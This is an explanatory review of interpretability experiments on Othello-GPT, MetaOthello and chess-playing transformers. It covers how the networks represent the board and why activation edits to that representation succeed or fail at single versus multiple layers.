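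If the network first computed the board and then used it to find legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found two layers for each position: the earliest at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the final linear map, applied at that layer, ranked every legal move above every illegal one.

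For the first half of the game, the board usually came before the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, increasingly often as the game went on. Getting all 64 squares right is demanding, and a move may depend on only a few of them. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 90% of the squares, and then with only the smallest set of discs that makes each legal move playable. The moves still came first in many late positions.

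Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a simpler rule, such as combining the fact that a square is empty with rough information about its neighbours. Nanda and colleagues suggested that Othello-GPT contains several circuits for predicting moves, some of which don't need the full board. They also suggested an alternative, in which the early layers make a rough prediction and the later layers use the board to correct it. The probes become less accurate near the end of the game, which would fit a network that no longer needs a perfect board, or one that can't always compute it and uses another method instead.

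The model still used its board representation to predict moves in these positions. In 1,000 cases from after move 30, editing that representation reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, about as large a reduction as in the main test. If a separate shortcut had been enough to keep the old moves among the top predictions, the error would have stayed high. But the result doesn't show that the model has only one way to predict moves. The researchers edited every layer, so a shortcut that uses the same directions for nearby discs would have received the altered information too.

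In the original network, edits at every layer still succeeded in the endgame. They should have failed if the network had switched to surface statistics by then, as Hazineh and colleagues suggested to explain why their single-layer edits worked poorly late in the game. The two experiments used different networks and different measures, and one changed a single disc while the other replaced the whole board. Even so, the comparison suggests that the network still depends on the board late in the game, and that an edit at one layer is easier to override when 30 or more unedited positions are available to attention.

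## How Othello-GPT works out a square from many overlapping rules

Researchers who traced backwards how Othello-GPT computes who owns a disc found that many attention heads and MLP neurons, spread over several layers and token positions, each contribute to the representation of the same square. This helps explain why an edit to that representation at one layer can fade, since later layers keep adding contributions that depend on the real game.

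### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only the facts that a researcher has thought to label. Dictionary learning looks for recurring patterns without labels. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to an Othello network of their own, with six layers and 128 numbers in the residual stream at each position. The method approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum

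x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each w is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalises large weights so that only a few features should be active at once. The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the positions where it was strongest. One feature, for example, was active when square f-1 held an opponent's disc.

They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of every attention layer and every MLP. Since the residual stream is the sum of these outputs, it is also a sum of features, and this makes it possible to trace where a later feature came from. If attention gives weight a to an earlier position, a feature there with strength w and direction d contributes roughly

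a × w × (e · Md)

to the later feature, where M is the attention head's weight matrix and e is the direction that the dictionary uses to detect the later feature. MLPs are not linear, so for them He and colleagues used an approximation.

### Six squares from three moves

In the main example from He et al., White plays b-4 on the eighth move and traps a black disc on c-3 against a white one on d-2. They number both columns and layers from 0. They found that the strongest feature in the attention output of layer 2 encodes the state of six squares. Its three largest contributors came from the layer 1 MLP, at three different token positions.

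| Token position | What the contributing feature encodes | What it adds at position 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Move 6, by White | d-2 belongs to the player who just moved | d-2 is White's |
| Move 7, by Black | c-2, d-3 and e-4 belong to the player who just moved | These three are Black's |
| Move 8, by White | c-3 and d-4 belong to the player who just moved | These two are White's |

One attention head carried the information from White's moves and another carried it from Black's, swapping the labels on the way.

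The network had computed the flip on c-3 one step earlier. Three features from the attention at layer 0 represented the discs played on d-2, c-3 and b-4 at moves 6, 7 and 8. The MLP at layer 1 combined them like an AND gate, registering the flip when the three discs in a row were white, black and white.

These three main contributors supply different squares, so they are not redundant with one another. But together they account for only a small part of the layer 2 feature's strength, and He and colleagues report that most of the other contributors mean the same or nearly the same thing. Removing one of these others would leave its near-equivalents in place.

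He and colleagues did not test this, because their method traces contributions without editing anything. They also studied only particular inputs, and they suspect that their penalty on the weights was too small. In the late MLPs, the number of active features approached 128, so the dictionary was not very sparse. Such a dictionary might spread one fact over several features, so the method could have produced some of the near-duplicates within a layer, but this would not explain contributors at separate layers or token positions.

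### Copies without dropout

He and his colleagues were struck by the redundancy because they had removed dropout from training, believing that it increases redundancy. Dropout silences a random fraction of units at each training step. If a fact depends on a single unit and the dropout rate is 10%, the fact is missing in one step out of ten. With two independent copies it is missing in one out of a hundred, and with three in one out of a thousand. Training should therefore favour copies. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) describes this effect in small networks, where redundant information survives when individual neurons drop out.

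*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) points out that dropout encourages a network to make only as many copies as it needs to survive the dropout rate used in training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that raising the dropout rate in small networks reduced the effective number of features by up to half, which it tentatively attributes to copies using up the available space.

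Dropout's effect on redundancy can be hard to detect in larger networks. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compared versions of an image classifier trained with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in the second-to-last layer and found that redundancy in the representation hardly changed. Dropout may add copies to an Othello network, but He and colleagues' result suggests that copies can form without it.

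Spare capacity is another possible cause of the redundancy. In the original Othello-GPT, the vector for a move already encodes that its square has just been filled. Yet for each of the 60 playable squares, the first MLP has a neuron that activates on that move and writes "not empty" to the residual stream again. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note on the network, suggests that the model may repeat this information because it has spare capacity. The network trained by He et al. was still redundant with about 1.2 million parameters, against 25 million in the original. But they did not measure how redundant it was, so the comparison can't show whether the smaller network had fewer copies.

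### A rule for one column

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general explanation in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong. They suggested that the network computes the board by adding up many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually correct.

The clearest example is neuron 421 in the layer 1 MLP (counting layers from 0). If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess because playing a disc on A4 often flips the discs next to it in the column. The rule does not apply elsewhere on the board, so other neurons would have to apply equivalent rules there.

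*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note linked from the report, follows neuron 421 through 50 games. In one position, the probe gave C4 about equal odds of being "mine" or "theirs" at layer 0 and correctly gave "theirs" at layer 1. Neuron 421 accounted for about 37% of that change, and two other neurons that also push squares below A4 towards "theirs" accounted for roughly another 30%.

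The rule doesn't depend on which player's discs are on B4 and C4. In six of the 50 games, one of those squares was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In seven others, at least one of them should have been "mine", but the neuron was active and pushed the square toward the wrong owner. The probes still showed the right owner by layer 4 in all seven games, so other components had outweighed the mistake.

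A reader's comment on the report suggests why the rules would be partial. To work out the flips from move 20 exactly, the network would need the finished board from move 19. If the board at position 19 is complete only after layer 5, the network can't use it at position 20 until layer 6, when the board at position 20 should already be finished. The network therefore has to compute that board from earlier boards that are only partly computed, and using several rough estimates can make up for errors in any single estimate.

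Another commenter questioned the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. An ordinary program that finds legal moves with nested loops also performs a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, they would look like a collection of unrelated rules, even though a short program had generated them. Lin and colleagues did not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the rules.

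### What overlapping rules predict for edits

If the network computes the owner of a square by adding up many contributions, silencing one of them should change little. In the C4 example, silencing neuron 421 would leave about 63% of the change at layer 1, and silencing the two similar neurons as well would leave about a third. These estimates come from adding up contributions, and the note doesn't report an experiment that silenced the neurons.

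An edit to the board direction can outweigh everything earlier layers have written at that position, but the rules in later layers still apply. The real moves are still available at unedited positions, so those rules would push the square back towards its real owner, just as later components corrected neuron 421 in the seven games where it was wrong. He and colleagues describe a similar process, in which attention retrieves an outdated board from an earlier move and newer information usually compensates for it.

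If this account is right, a single edit should last best when it is made after most of the rules for the board have run. This fits Baldwin's results, which were cleanest at layers 4 and 5.

### Silencing the rules

Lin and colleagues tested the second stage of the computation, in which the network computes moves from the board state. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that each identified a group of these patterns for one move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99.

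When Lin and colleagues silenced these neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5% on average. Silencing them in layer 7 raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there make legal moves less likely. Lin and colleagues suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since the network learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely. If so, the last layer might also hide some of the damage from edits to earlier layers.

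*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* provides a stronger test because the researchers silenced all the neurons they could find for a given pattern. They first fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. For each square, the researchers then chose two patterns that each make it a legal move, a target and a control, and set the target's neurons to zero. They compared positions containing only the target pattern with positions containing only the control. The effect was clearest for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, and the table gives the results for those squares.

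| Probability of the move after silencing | Target pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons help produce the moves that their trees describe, but in about two-thirds of the target cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. The researchers concluded that they had missed other mechanisms. Some of the remaining probability may also be correct play, because the researchers excluded only the control pattern, and a third line of discs could have kept the move legal.

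The silenced moves also usually still scored higher than the illegal ones. In one example, a move's score fell from 8.6 to 4.0, while illegal moves scored about 2.2. Across the 48 squares, the top-ranked moves were all legal 99.8% of the time even after the silencing. The ranking measure that Li and colleagues used for their edits would therefore have shown almost no effect.

Silencing many rules at once lowers accuracy much more. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed all the well-described neurons from whole layers, especially layers 5 and 6, but stayed high when they replaced the same neurons with the outputs of the decision trees.

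*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models solving sums. It identified neurons for rules such as "the result is between 150 and 180". Silencing the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Silencing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the rules that applied to a sum, lowered accuracy almost to zero.

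### A test the rules failed

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), based on a bachelor's thesis, Maar reported a result against the overlapping-rules account. He defined rules for flipping discs, each given by a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line, and matched neurons to them. For each move, he replaced the activity of all other neurons in a layer with its average and checked whether the remaining neurons still flipped the right discs. They did no better than when he averaged out every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained.

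Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. The evidence is mild because he tested only one family of rules, checked only one example thoroughly and could not exclude a programming error. The rules he tested were also exact, whereas neuron 421 follows an approximate one. If the network flips discs by adding up many approximate rules, keeping only the neurons that match exact rules would remove most of the computation.

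His other results suggest redundancy in attention. He found that attention copies a square's colour from roughly the past ten moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those that flipped the disc. In one game, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18. At the next position, attention corrected it using information from move 16, when the disc had flipped. A simplified version reproduced the colours in the real attention output 82% of the time.

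Just before the final MLP, Maar also removed everything that layers 1 to 6 had added to the stream, keeping only the outputs of layer 0 and the last attention layer. The network's top prediction was then illegal 0.061% of the time, up from 0.007% normally. The last attention layer had still received the full stream at every position, including the current one, so most of the information the final MLP needed could reach it through that layer alone.

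## MetaOthello: an edit at one layer that works

In the experiments so far, changing one disc worked most reliably when researchers repeated the edit at several layers. *MetaOthello*, a study of transformers trained on variants of Othello, reports an edit that works at almost any single layer. It leaves the discs unchanged and rotates the network's whole representation, so that a game written in one notation becomes the same game written in another.

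### Four games in one set of tokens

The networks are the same size as the original Othello-GPT. The researchers trained some of them on 20 million games of one variant and others on 20 million games of each of two variants. Layers are numbered from 1.

| Game | Which moves are legal | What happens to trapped discs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Moves that trap an opposing disc | All of them flip | None |
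| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Only the two at the ends of the trapped line flip | None |
| DelFlank | Moves next to one of the player's own discs | They leave the board | The starting discs are spread out |
| Iago | Same as Classic | All of them flip | Each token stands for a different square |

NoMidFlip differs from Classic only when a move traps at least three discs in a line. If a player traps discs on C2, C3 and C4, all three flip in Classic, but C3 keeps its colour in NoMidFlip.

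Iago is Classic in a different notation. In the data released with *MetaOthello*, both games use the same 64 square tokens, but Iago shuffles which token stands for which square. Every Classic game therefore corresponds to an Iago game with the same moves written in different tokens.

No token identifies the game, so the network has to infer it from the moves. A move that is illegal in one game rules that game out. Moves that are legal in both games also provide some evidence, because the training games consist of randomly chosen legal moves. If Classic allows six moves at some point and NoMidFlip allows nine, a move legal in both has a probability of 1/6 in Classic and 1/9 in NoMidFlip, so it multiplies the odds of Classic over NoMidFlip by 1.5. Multiplying these ratios over a whole game gives the exact odds.

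Many sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip, so the network can remain uncertain for a long time about which game is being played. It rarely stays uncertain for long between Classic and DelFlank, because their legal sequences soon diverge. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic at move 5 and about 19 at move 10.

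### The alpha score

The games differ in how many moves are legal at a time, so a raw prediction error would make some games look harder than they are. The researchers therefore score predictions with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives equal probability to all 65 possible moves (64 squares and a pass). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as a prediction moves away from P. A perfect prediction scores 1, and uniform guessing scores 0. A network that confidently predicts the wrong moves scores below 0.

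Suppose eight moves are legal, and the network divides 90% of its probability equally among them. D(P‖Q) is then ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and D(P‖U) is ln(65/8), or about 2.1, so α is about 0.95. The same prediction would get a perfect score on the ranking measure used for the original Othello-GPT edits, so the two kinds of score can't be compared directly.

All the networks scored above 0.98. The one trained on both Classic and Iago scored 0.992 on Classic games and 0.991 on Iago games.

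### Turning Classic into Iago

To convert one notation into the other inside the network, the researchers collected pairs of activation vectors, x from Classic and y from Iago. They then looked for a single 512×512 matrix Ω that brings each x as close as possible to its partner:

minimise Σ |Ωx − y|², with ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition on the right makes Ω orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the vectors but can't stretch them or change the angles between them. This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The researchers pooled pairs from all layers and token positions, so the same Ω has to fit all of them.

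They then gave the network new Classic games, multiplied the residual stream by Ω after one layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They scored the output against the correct moves in Iago notation. With no rotation (the null edit), α was −2.9. In the example with eight legal moves, that score would mean the network gave a typical correct Iago move about 1/3,500 of the probability it should have had.

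Applying the rotation at any single layer from 1 to 7 raised α almost to the network's normal score on Iago games, and α stayed there at every move number. Applying it at layer 8 gave a high α for the first prediction, but α then fell as the game went on.

### Which token positions the rotation covers

The paper does not state whether the researchers rotated the residual stream at every token position or only at the last one, but its description suggests every position. It refers to rotating "the residual stream" at a layer, without mentioning a last position, and says that this converts the computation in the remaining layers. The researchers also fitted Ω to activations from all positions.

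The result at layer 1 supports this reading. If the researchers had rotated only the last position there, the later layers would have had to finish the board by combining an Iago vector with earlier vectors still in Classic notation, which would make near-perfect play late in the game hard to explain. Baldwin's early-layer replacements, which apparently covered only the last position, mostly didn't persist.

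### Why layer 8 is different

The researchers attribute the exception to layer 8's position. Only the final linear map comes after it, so a rotation there can translate the output but can't change the computation that produced it. They argue that translating the output is nearly enough early in the game. Later, the vector contains more information about the game state, all computed in Classic notation, and one rotation at the end can't correct this. They add that the later layers are more specialised, so a matrix fitted to all layers at once works less well for them.

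How well Ω fits probably matters most. If Ω turned the layer 8 vector of a Classic game exactly into that of its Iago twin, the final linear map would produce the correct Iago moves without further computation. Since the score falls as the game gets longer, Ω must become less accurate at layer 8. It may also be somewhat inaccurate at earlier layers, where the remaining layers can correct small errors. Fitting a separate rotation to layer 8 would show whether a rotation can work there even though this shared one fails.

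Late board edits in other Othello networks failed because they left in place the moves the networks had already computed. The rotation changes both those moves and the board.

### Comparing the boards

The researchers also compared the linear probes that read the board in different games. Each probe has 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. They measured the cosine similarity between matching directions in networks trained on two games, first without any alignment and then after rotating one set of directions to best match the other. For this test, they fitted a separate rotation at each layer.

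| Probes compared | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and later layers | At most about 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | About 0.03 | About 0.68 |

A rotation alone can produce the 0.68 for random directions, because in 512 dimensions it has about 131,000 free parameters, enough to bring 192 unrelated pairs of directions fairly close together. The 0.98 for Iago is far above that, so the two boards have nearly the same internal geometry.

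The researchers conclude that the network learns one abstract structure for both games. Their results would also fit two separate board representations, one for each notation, whose directions are arranged in the same way. Before rotation, the Classic and Iago directions are no more alike than random ones, and 512 dimensions leave enough room for both sets. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that transformers trained separately to compute the same function also differ by a rotation, and that one fitted rotation is enough to transfer steering vectors (directions added to change a network's behaviour) between them. Those networks share no weights, so a rotation that fits well can't show that two games share a single representation.

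For the games that use the same tokens, the researchers tested whether a board edit transfers between variants. They took the direction for a square from the Classic probe and added it to the residual stream during a game of another variant, to flip or erase the disc. These edits were nearly as effective as edits with the variant's own probe, even for DelFlank, where the directions are much less similar. The paper shows the error rates only in a chart.

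The researchers made these edits at all eight layers and multiplied each direction by 5, which they acknowledge may be stronger than necessary. A Classic direction with a similarity of 0.67 to the DelFlank one still pushes the stream about two-thirds as far in the right direction. Over eight layers, that adds up to more than five layers of edits with the DelFlank probe. The transfer shows that the directions overlap enough to work when the edit is strong, but not that the network uses the same direction in both games.

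### Editing which game is being played

For another kind of single-layer edit, the researchers trained probes to estimate which game a sequence came from and took the difference between the directions for the two games. They then added this difference to the stream at one layer, on sequences that were legal in both games.

In the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, this edit made moves that follow NoMidFlip's rules clearly more likely at layer 5 but had little or no effect at any other layer. Up to layer 4, the probes identified the game no better than a linear classifier trained on the list of moves, while from layer 5 onwards they were about 90% accurate. A likely explanation is that the network computes which game is being played at layer 5, replacing whatever an earlier edit added, and has already used the result by layer 6.

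The edit at layer 5 hardly changed the NoMidFlip board that probes decoded from later layers, even on squares whose state differs between the two games. So the network's moves shifted towards the other game's rules without a matching change in the decoded board. The researchers regard this as unresolved, because their board edits had suggested that the network uses much the same representation for both games. They propose the network may also use nonlinear mechanisms that their probes can't detect.

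In the network trained on Classic and DelFlank, the effective layers came earlier. Early in the game, edits within the first three layers achieved about 75% of the possible improvement towards DelFlank's moves, but this fell to about 30% by move 30. An edit at layer 5 had no effect.

Here the early edit also changed the board. On sequences legal in both games, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 normally classified only 67.1% of squares correctly, while the Classic probe classified roughly 99% correctly. The network was in effect representing a Classic board, and Classic is by far the more likely game for such a sequence. Adding the game direction raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4% at layer 1 and 75.8% at layer 2. As with Baldwin's edits to whose turn it was, one early change altered many squares because later layers used the edited fact to compute them. But most of the gap remained,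 so the edit didn't produce a full DelFlank board.

The researchers trained each network only once, so it isn't clear whether the same layers would matter in another training run.

### Rotating everything or changing one square

The rotation changes every fact in the residual stream at once and keeps them consistent with each other. After the edit, both the board and the moves that led to it are in Iago notation. If a later layer recomputes who owns a square from those moves, its answer should match the edited board. The network was also trained on millions of games like the one it now represents.

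Changing one square while leaving the rest of the representation intact makes the edited disc inconsistent with the moves played, so any overlapping rules in later layers would push it back towards its real colour.

If the researchers rotated every token position, they changed everything that later layers receive, so an exact rotation would necessarily work at any layer. The experiment also shows that one simple matrix is close enough to exact to work at seven different layers. It does not test whether an edit to one square would last if made at only one layer. When the researchers edited squares, they intervened at all eight layers, and they leave single-layer edits to future work.

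The rotation changes more facts than a square edit does and probably covers more positions, so comparing them also can't show which difference matters more. Rotating only the last token position at one layer would help separate these effects. If the network then returned to Classic moves, the unedited positions would be enough to undo even a change to every fact in the vector.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes a case between these two, in a language model adding three-digit numbers. After about layer 17, the answer depends almost entirely on the last token position, and attention to other positions hardly matters. The researchers changed single digits of the answer there. A direction for a digit failed in a context with a different next-higher digit, but worked after they rotated it with a learned map. An edit to one fact can therefore succeed without changing earlier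 positions once the model has stopped using them. This is harder to do in Othello-GPT, because the network may have already turned the board into moves by the time the earlier positions stop mattering.

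## Chess: deleting a piece at one layer and at several

Editing the best single layer of a chess network can work nearly as well as editing four. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, erased a piece from a transformer's activations and measured how often the model's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. The rate was 90.4% when he edited four layers and 85.5% when he edited only the best one. His single-layer edit still changed the activations at every token position, whereas Li and colleagues edited only the last position in Othello-GPT.

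### Chess games as text

Karvonen wanted to know whether board edits work on networks trained on real games. The Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on human games had performed poorly, and he suspected roughly 130,000 training games were too few. Chess has billions of recorded games, so he used 16 million from Lichess.

He trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both have 512 numbers in the residual stream. They take in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time and predict the next character, so a single move takes up several token positions. The small network plays legal moves 99.6% of the time and the large one 99.8%. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks can't be choosing legal moves just by recalling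 whole games.

Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each square at each layer. Each probe picks one of 13 states for its square, which is either empty or holds one of six piece types from either side. He used the "mine" and "yours" labels that had worked for Othello. The probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the small network (99.1%) and layer 12 of the large one (99.6%), compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

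The large network took twice as many layers to work out the board slightly more accurately, although he had thought it most efficient for a network to work out the board as early as possible and then use it to choose a move. The best layer for an edit therefore probably varies with the depth of the network.

### Deleting the piece about to move

Suppose the network's most likely move is White's pawn from C2 to C3. The test has four steps.

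1. Record which piece the network is about to move and the square it stands on.
2. Remove that piece from a copy of the board.
3. Subtract the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream x:

   x′ = x − αp

Here p is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. The text of the game stays the same.
4. Sample five moves from the edited network and count how many are legal on the changed board.

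Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* explains that he deleted the piece about to move because deleting a random piece would have left most of the network's moves legal, and the test would have shown little. His code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, covers White's first 30 moves and skips cases where the king is about to move, because a legal chess position needs both kings.

The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

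| Network | Changed board, no edit | Changed board, after the edit | Original board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 85.4 |

The null edit scores about 41% because the unedited network sometimes samples a move by another piece. Relative to that baseline, the edit removed 84% of the illegal moves in the small network and 87% in the large one.

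This edit only erases a piece, so a network could score well just by not moving the deleted pawn. The last column shows that both networks also made moves that are legal only with the pawn gone, such as moving a queen onto the square the pawn still occupies in the real game. After the edit, the small network's moves were legal on the changed board 8.6 percentage points more often than on the original, so at least 8.6% of its moves were of this kind. For the large network, the minimum is 6.6%.

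### Which token positions the edit covers

Karvonen subtracts the same vector at every token position, although his formula describes only one activation vector and doesn't mention positions. He writes that subtracting the vector from a layer's bias term gives an equivalent edit. This is true only if the edit covers every position, because the bias is a constant that the layer adds at every position. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* confirms this. It subtracts the vector at every character of the game so far and continues to do so while the network writes its next move.

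The edit therefore covers a complete cut, and no earlier position passes on an unedited copy of the pawn along the direction p. Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that editing the whole cut might work better than their own edits to the last position.

But Karvonen's edit changes only one direction in each vector, so later layers could still restore the pawn from other information in the vector, such as the record of the moves.

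The edit is also crude because it applies to moves before the piece arrived. If a knight reached F3 on move 12, the code subtracts "my knight on F3" from the first 11 moves as well, when no knight stood there. The code reads the board at the full stop after each move number, just before White moves. At other characters, particularly those before a move by Black, the same direction may represent something else.

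### One layer against four

Karvonen repeated the deletion in the small network, editing one layer at a time.

| Layer, counting from 1 | Layer, counting from 0 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 6 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 42.5 |

The best result is at layer 4 in the paper's text but layer 5 in its table. These are probably the same layer, counted from 0 in the text and from 1 in the table. The code counts from 0, and its saved board probes for the two networks are numbered 5 and 11, which correspond to the paper's best layers, 6 and 12. If the paper's list of edit settings also counts from 0, the multi-layer edit at "layers 4–7" covered the last four layers, starting with the best single layer. In that case, adding the other three raised the success rate by only 4.9 percentage points.

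The most successful edit listed for the large network changed every second layer from 5 to 13. With this edit, 92.0% of the moves were still legal, so an edit doesn't have to be repeated at every layer to last.

Karvonen found that the edit strength α should be smaller when an edit covers more layers, and that a single-layer edit needs a much larger α. If pushes at successive layers add up as in Othello-GPT, α = 1.5 at each of four layers gives a total push of about 6. Karvonen did not list α for the single-layer edits, so part of the remaining 4.9-point gap could come from a difference in total strength.

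The low scores in the early layers are harder to interpret. Karvonen compares the single-layer rates directly with the multi-layer rate, which implies that both count sampled moves. If so, editing layer 1 or 2 scored below the null edit's 41%. An α close to zero would have kept the score at 41%, so at those layers he must have used an edit strong enough to damage the network's play. The code also records whether the network's single most likely move is legal. If the scores use that measure instead, the null edit would score almost zero, because the deleted piece is the one the network was about to move, and 7.7% would be a small success.

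Under either measure, single-layer edits work too well at the middle layers to support a general claim that they fail. An edit at layer 5 with a large enough α has most of the effect of the four-layer edit. But the rate falls to 73.4% at layer 4 and to 56.8% at layer 7. An experimenter who tried only layer 2 or layer 8 could easily conclude that the network doesn't use its board representation, or that it has another copy elsewhere. Editing several layers makes the result less sensitive to the choice of layer.

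### Choosing the strength for each move

Karvonen also tried many values of α for each position and kept whichever produced the most legal moves. This raised the rate to about 98%. Most of the failures at a fixed α could therefore be fixed by choosing a different α, and they don't show that the network was relying on an unedited copy of the piece.

He treats the 98% as an upper bound, because he chose the strength after seeing which moves were legal. Luck may also have inflated it slightly, since he tested each strength on its own random sample of five moves and kept the best result.

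To set the strength in advance, he tried choosing α so that the probe's score for the deleted piece would always reach the same target t. Subtracting αp changes the score from x·w to x·w − α(p·w), where w is the probe's vector for that piece, so the required strength is

α = (x·w − t) / (p·w)

Adjusting α to bring the probe to the same reading each time did not make the network's moves more reliable. With a target of −10, it did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using the same α everywhere.

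Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied this problem in their own 12-layer chess network. Using 500 games, they deleted the piece about to move and added up the probability that the network then gave to legal continuations. They varied the strength of the edit from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, relative to the size of the normalised activation vector. At a suitable strength, such as 0.3, the network gave legal continuations 92% of the probability on average for every move except the first.

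The range of strengths that worked was narrow, and it changed during the game. Davis and Sukthankar approximated its centre at move n as

0.3 + 0.7e^(−n)

This gives 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and almost exactly 0.3 from the fifth on. They suggest the range narrows because the residual stream holds more detailed information later in the game, which a strong edit can overwrite. A fixed strength chosen on opening moves could therefore be too strong a few moves later, and the resulting illegal moves would look like a failure to change the board.

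### Less distinct pawns

When Karvonen deleted the C2 pawn, the probes no longer detected it, but their readings for the other white pawns also became less distinct. This is probably because the directions for different squares overlap, as they do in Othello-GPT. Editing every character of the game could add to the effect.

The legal-move rate can miss such damage. If the edit weakens the network's representation of the pawn on D2, the network may move a knight instead, which counts as a success. Even a network that no longer represented any of its pawns could score well by moving only its other pieces. The Othello measure is stricter because it also counts as errors any legal moves missing from the network's top choices.

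*Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* reports that simply subtracting the direction for the piece worked better than two edits that seemed more complete. Karvonen tried also adding the direction for an empty square, which lowered the success rate, and he tried the gradient method that Li and colleagues had used.

### The layer where an edit works best

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested deletions on a much larger scale, with nearly 500,000 edits to a 12-layer chess network. They trained the network on 94 million Lichess games, representing each square in a move as one token. After an edit, the network gave legal continuations on the changed board 88.8% of the probability on average, up from 41.0% with no edit. They appear to have edited only the last token position. If so, a deletion can succeed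 even when earlier positions still encode the piece.

The direction of the edit mattered greatly. Editing with a random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. Davis and colleagues also tried directions from sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning, and reached only 41%, about the same as with no edit. Someone who had tried only those directions might have blamed redundancy for the failure, but edits along the probe's directions worked in the same network.

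Another test added the activation vector from six tokens later in the same game. The network then gave 62.0% of its probability to moves legal on the later board and 55.0% to moves legal on the original one. Because the current vector was still present, the sum probably represented a mixture of the two boards, which may explain why the network's predictions fit neither board well.

The researchers also edited several squares at once. After White moved a pawn to E4 and Black replied with a pawn to D5, the network assigned 75.8% probability to capturing Black's pawn. The researchers then added black pawns on D7 and E5 and removed those on D5 and E7, to match the board if Black had played E5 instead. White's E4 pawn can't move on that board, and the probability of moving it fell almost to zero. The network assigned 76% to moving the D2 pawn. Human players usually bring out a knight in that position,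 so the edit seems to have changed which moves the network treated as legal without fully reproducing its normal play there.

The January 2026 preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* also compares layers. Edits to the input vectors or after layer 1 had very little effect. Edits began to work at layer 2, worked best from layers 3 to 7, and then became less effective, even though the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. The preprint's explanation is similar to the one Li and colleagues gave for Othello-GPT, that early edits come before the network has encoded the piece and late edits come after it has used that information.

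Karvonen's small network shows the same pattern, with its best edit one layer before its most accurate probe. The preprint's evidence is less clear on how well editing a single layer can work. Its overall average of 88.8% is too high to come from equal numbers of single-layer edits at every layer if edits at the earliest layers did almost nothing. Either the average leaves out some layers or some edits covered more than one. The peer-reviewed version, published in March, drops the comparison between layers.

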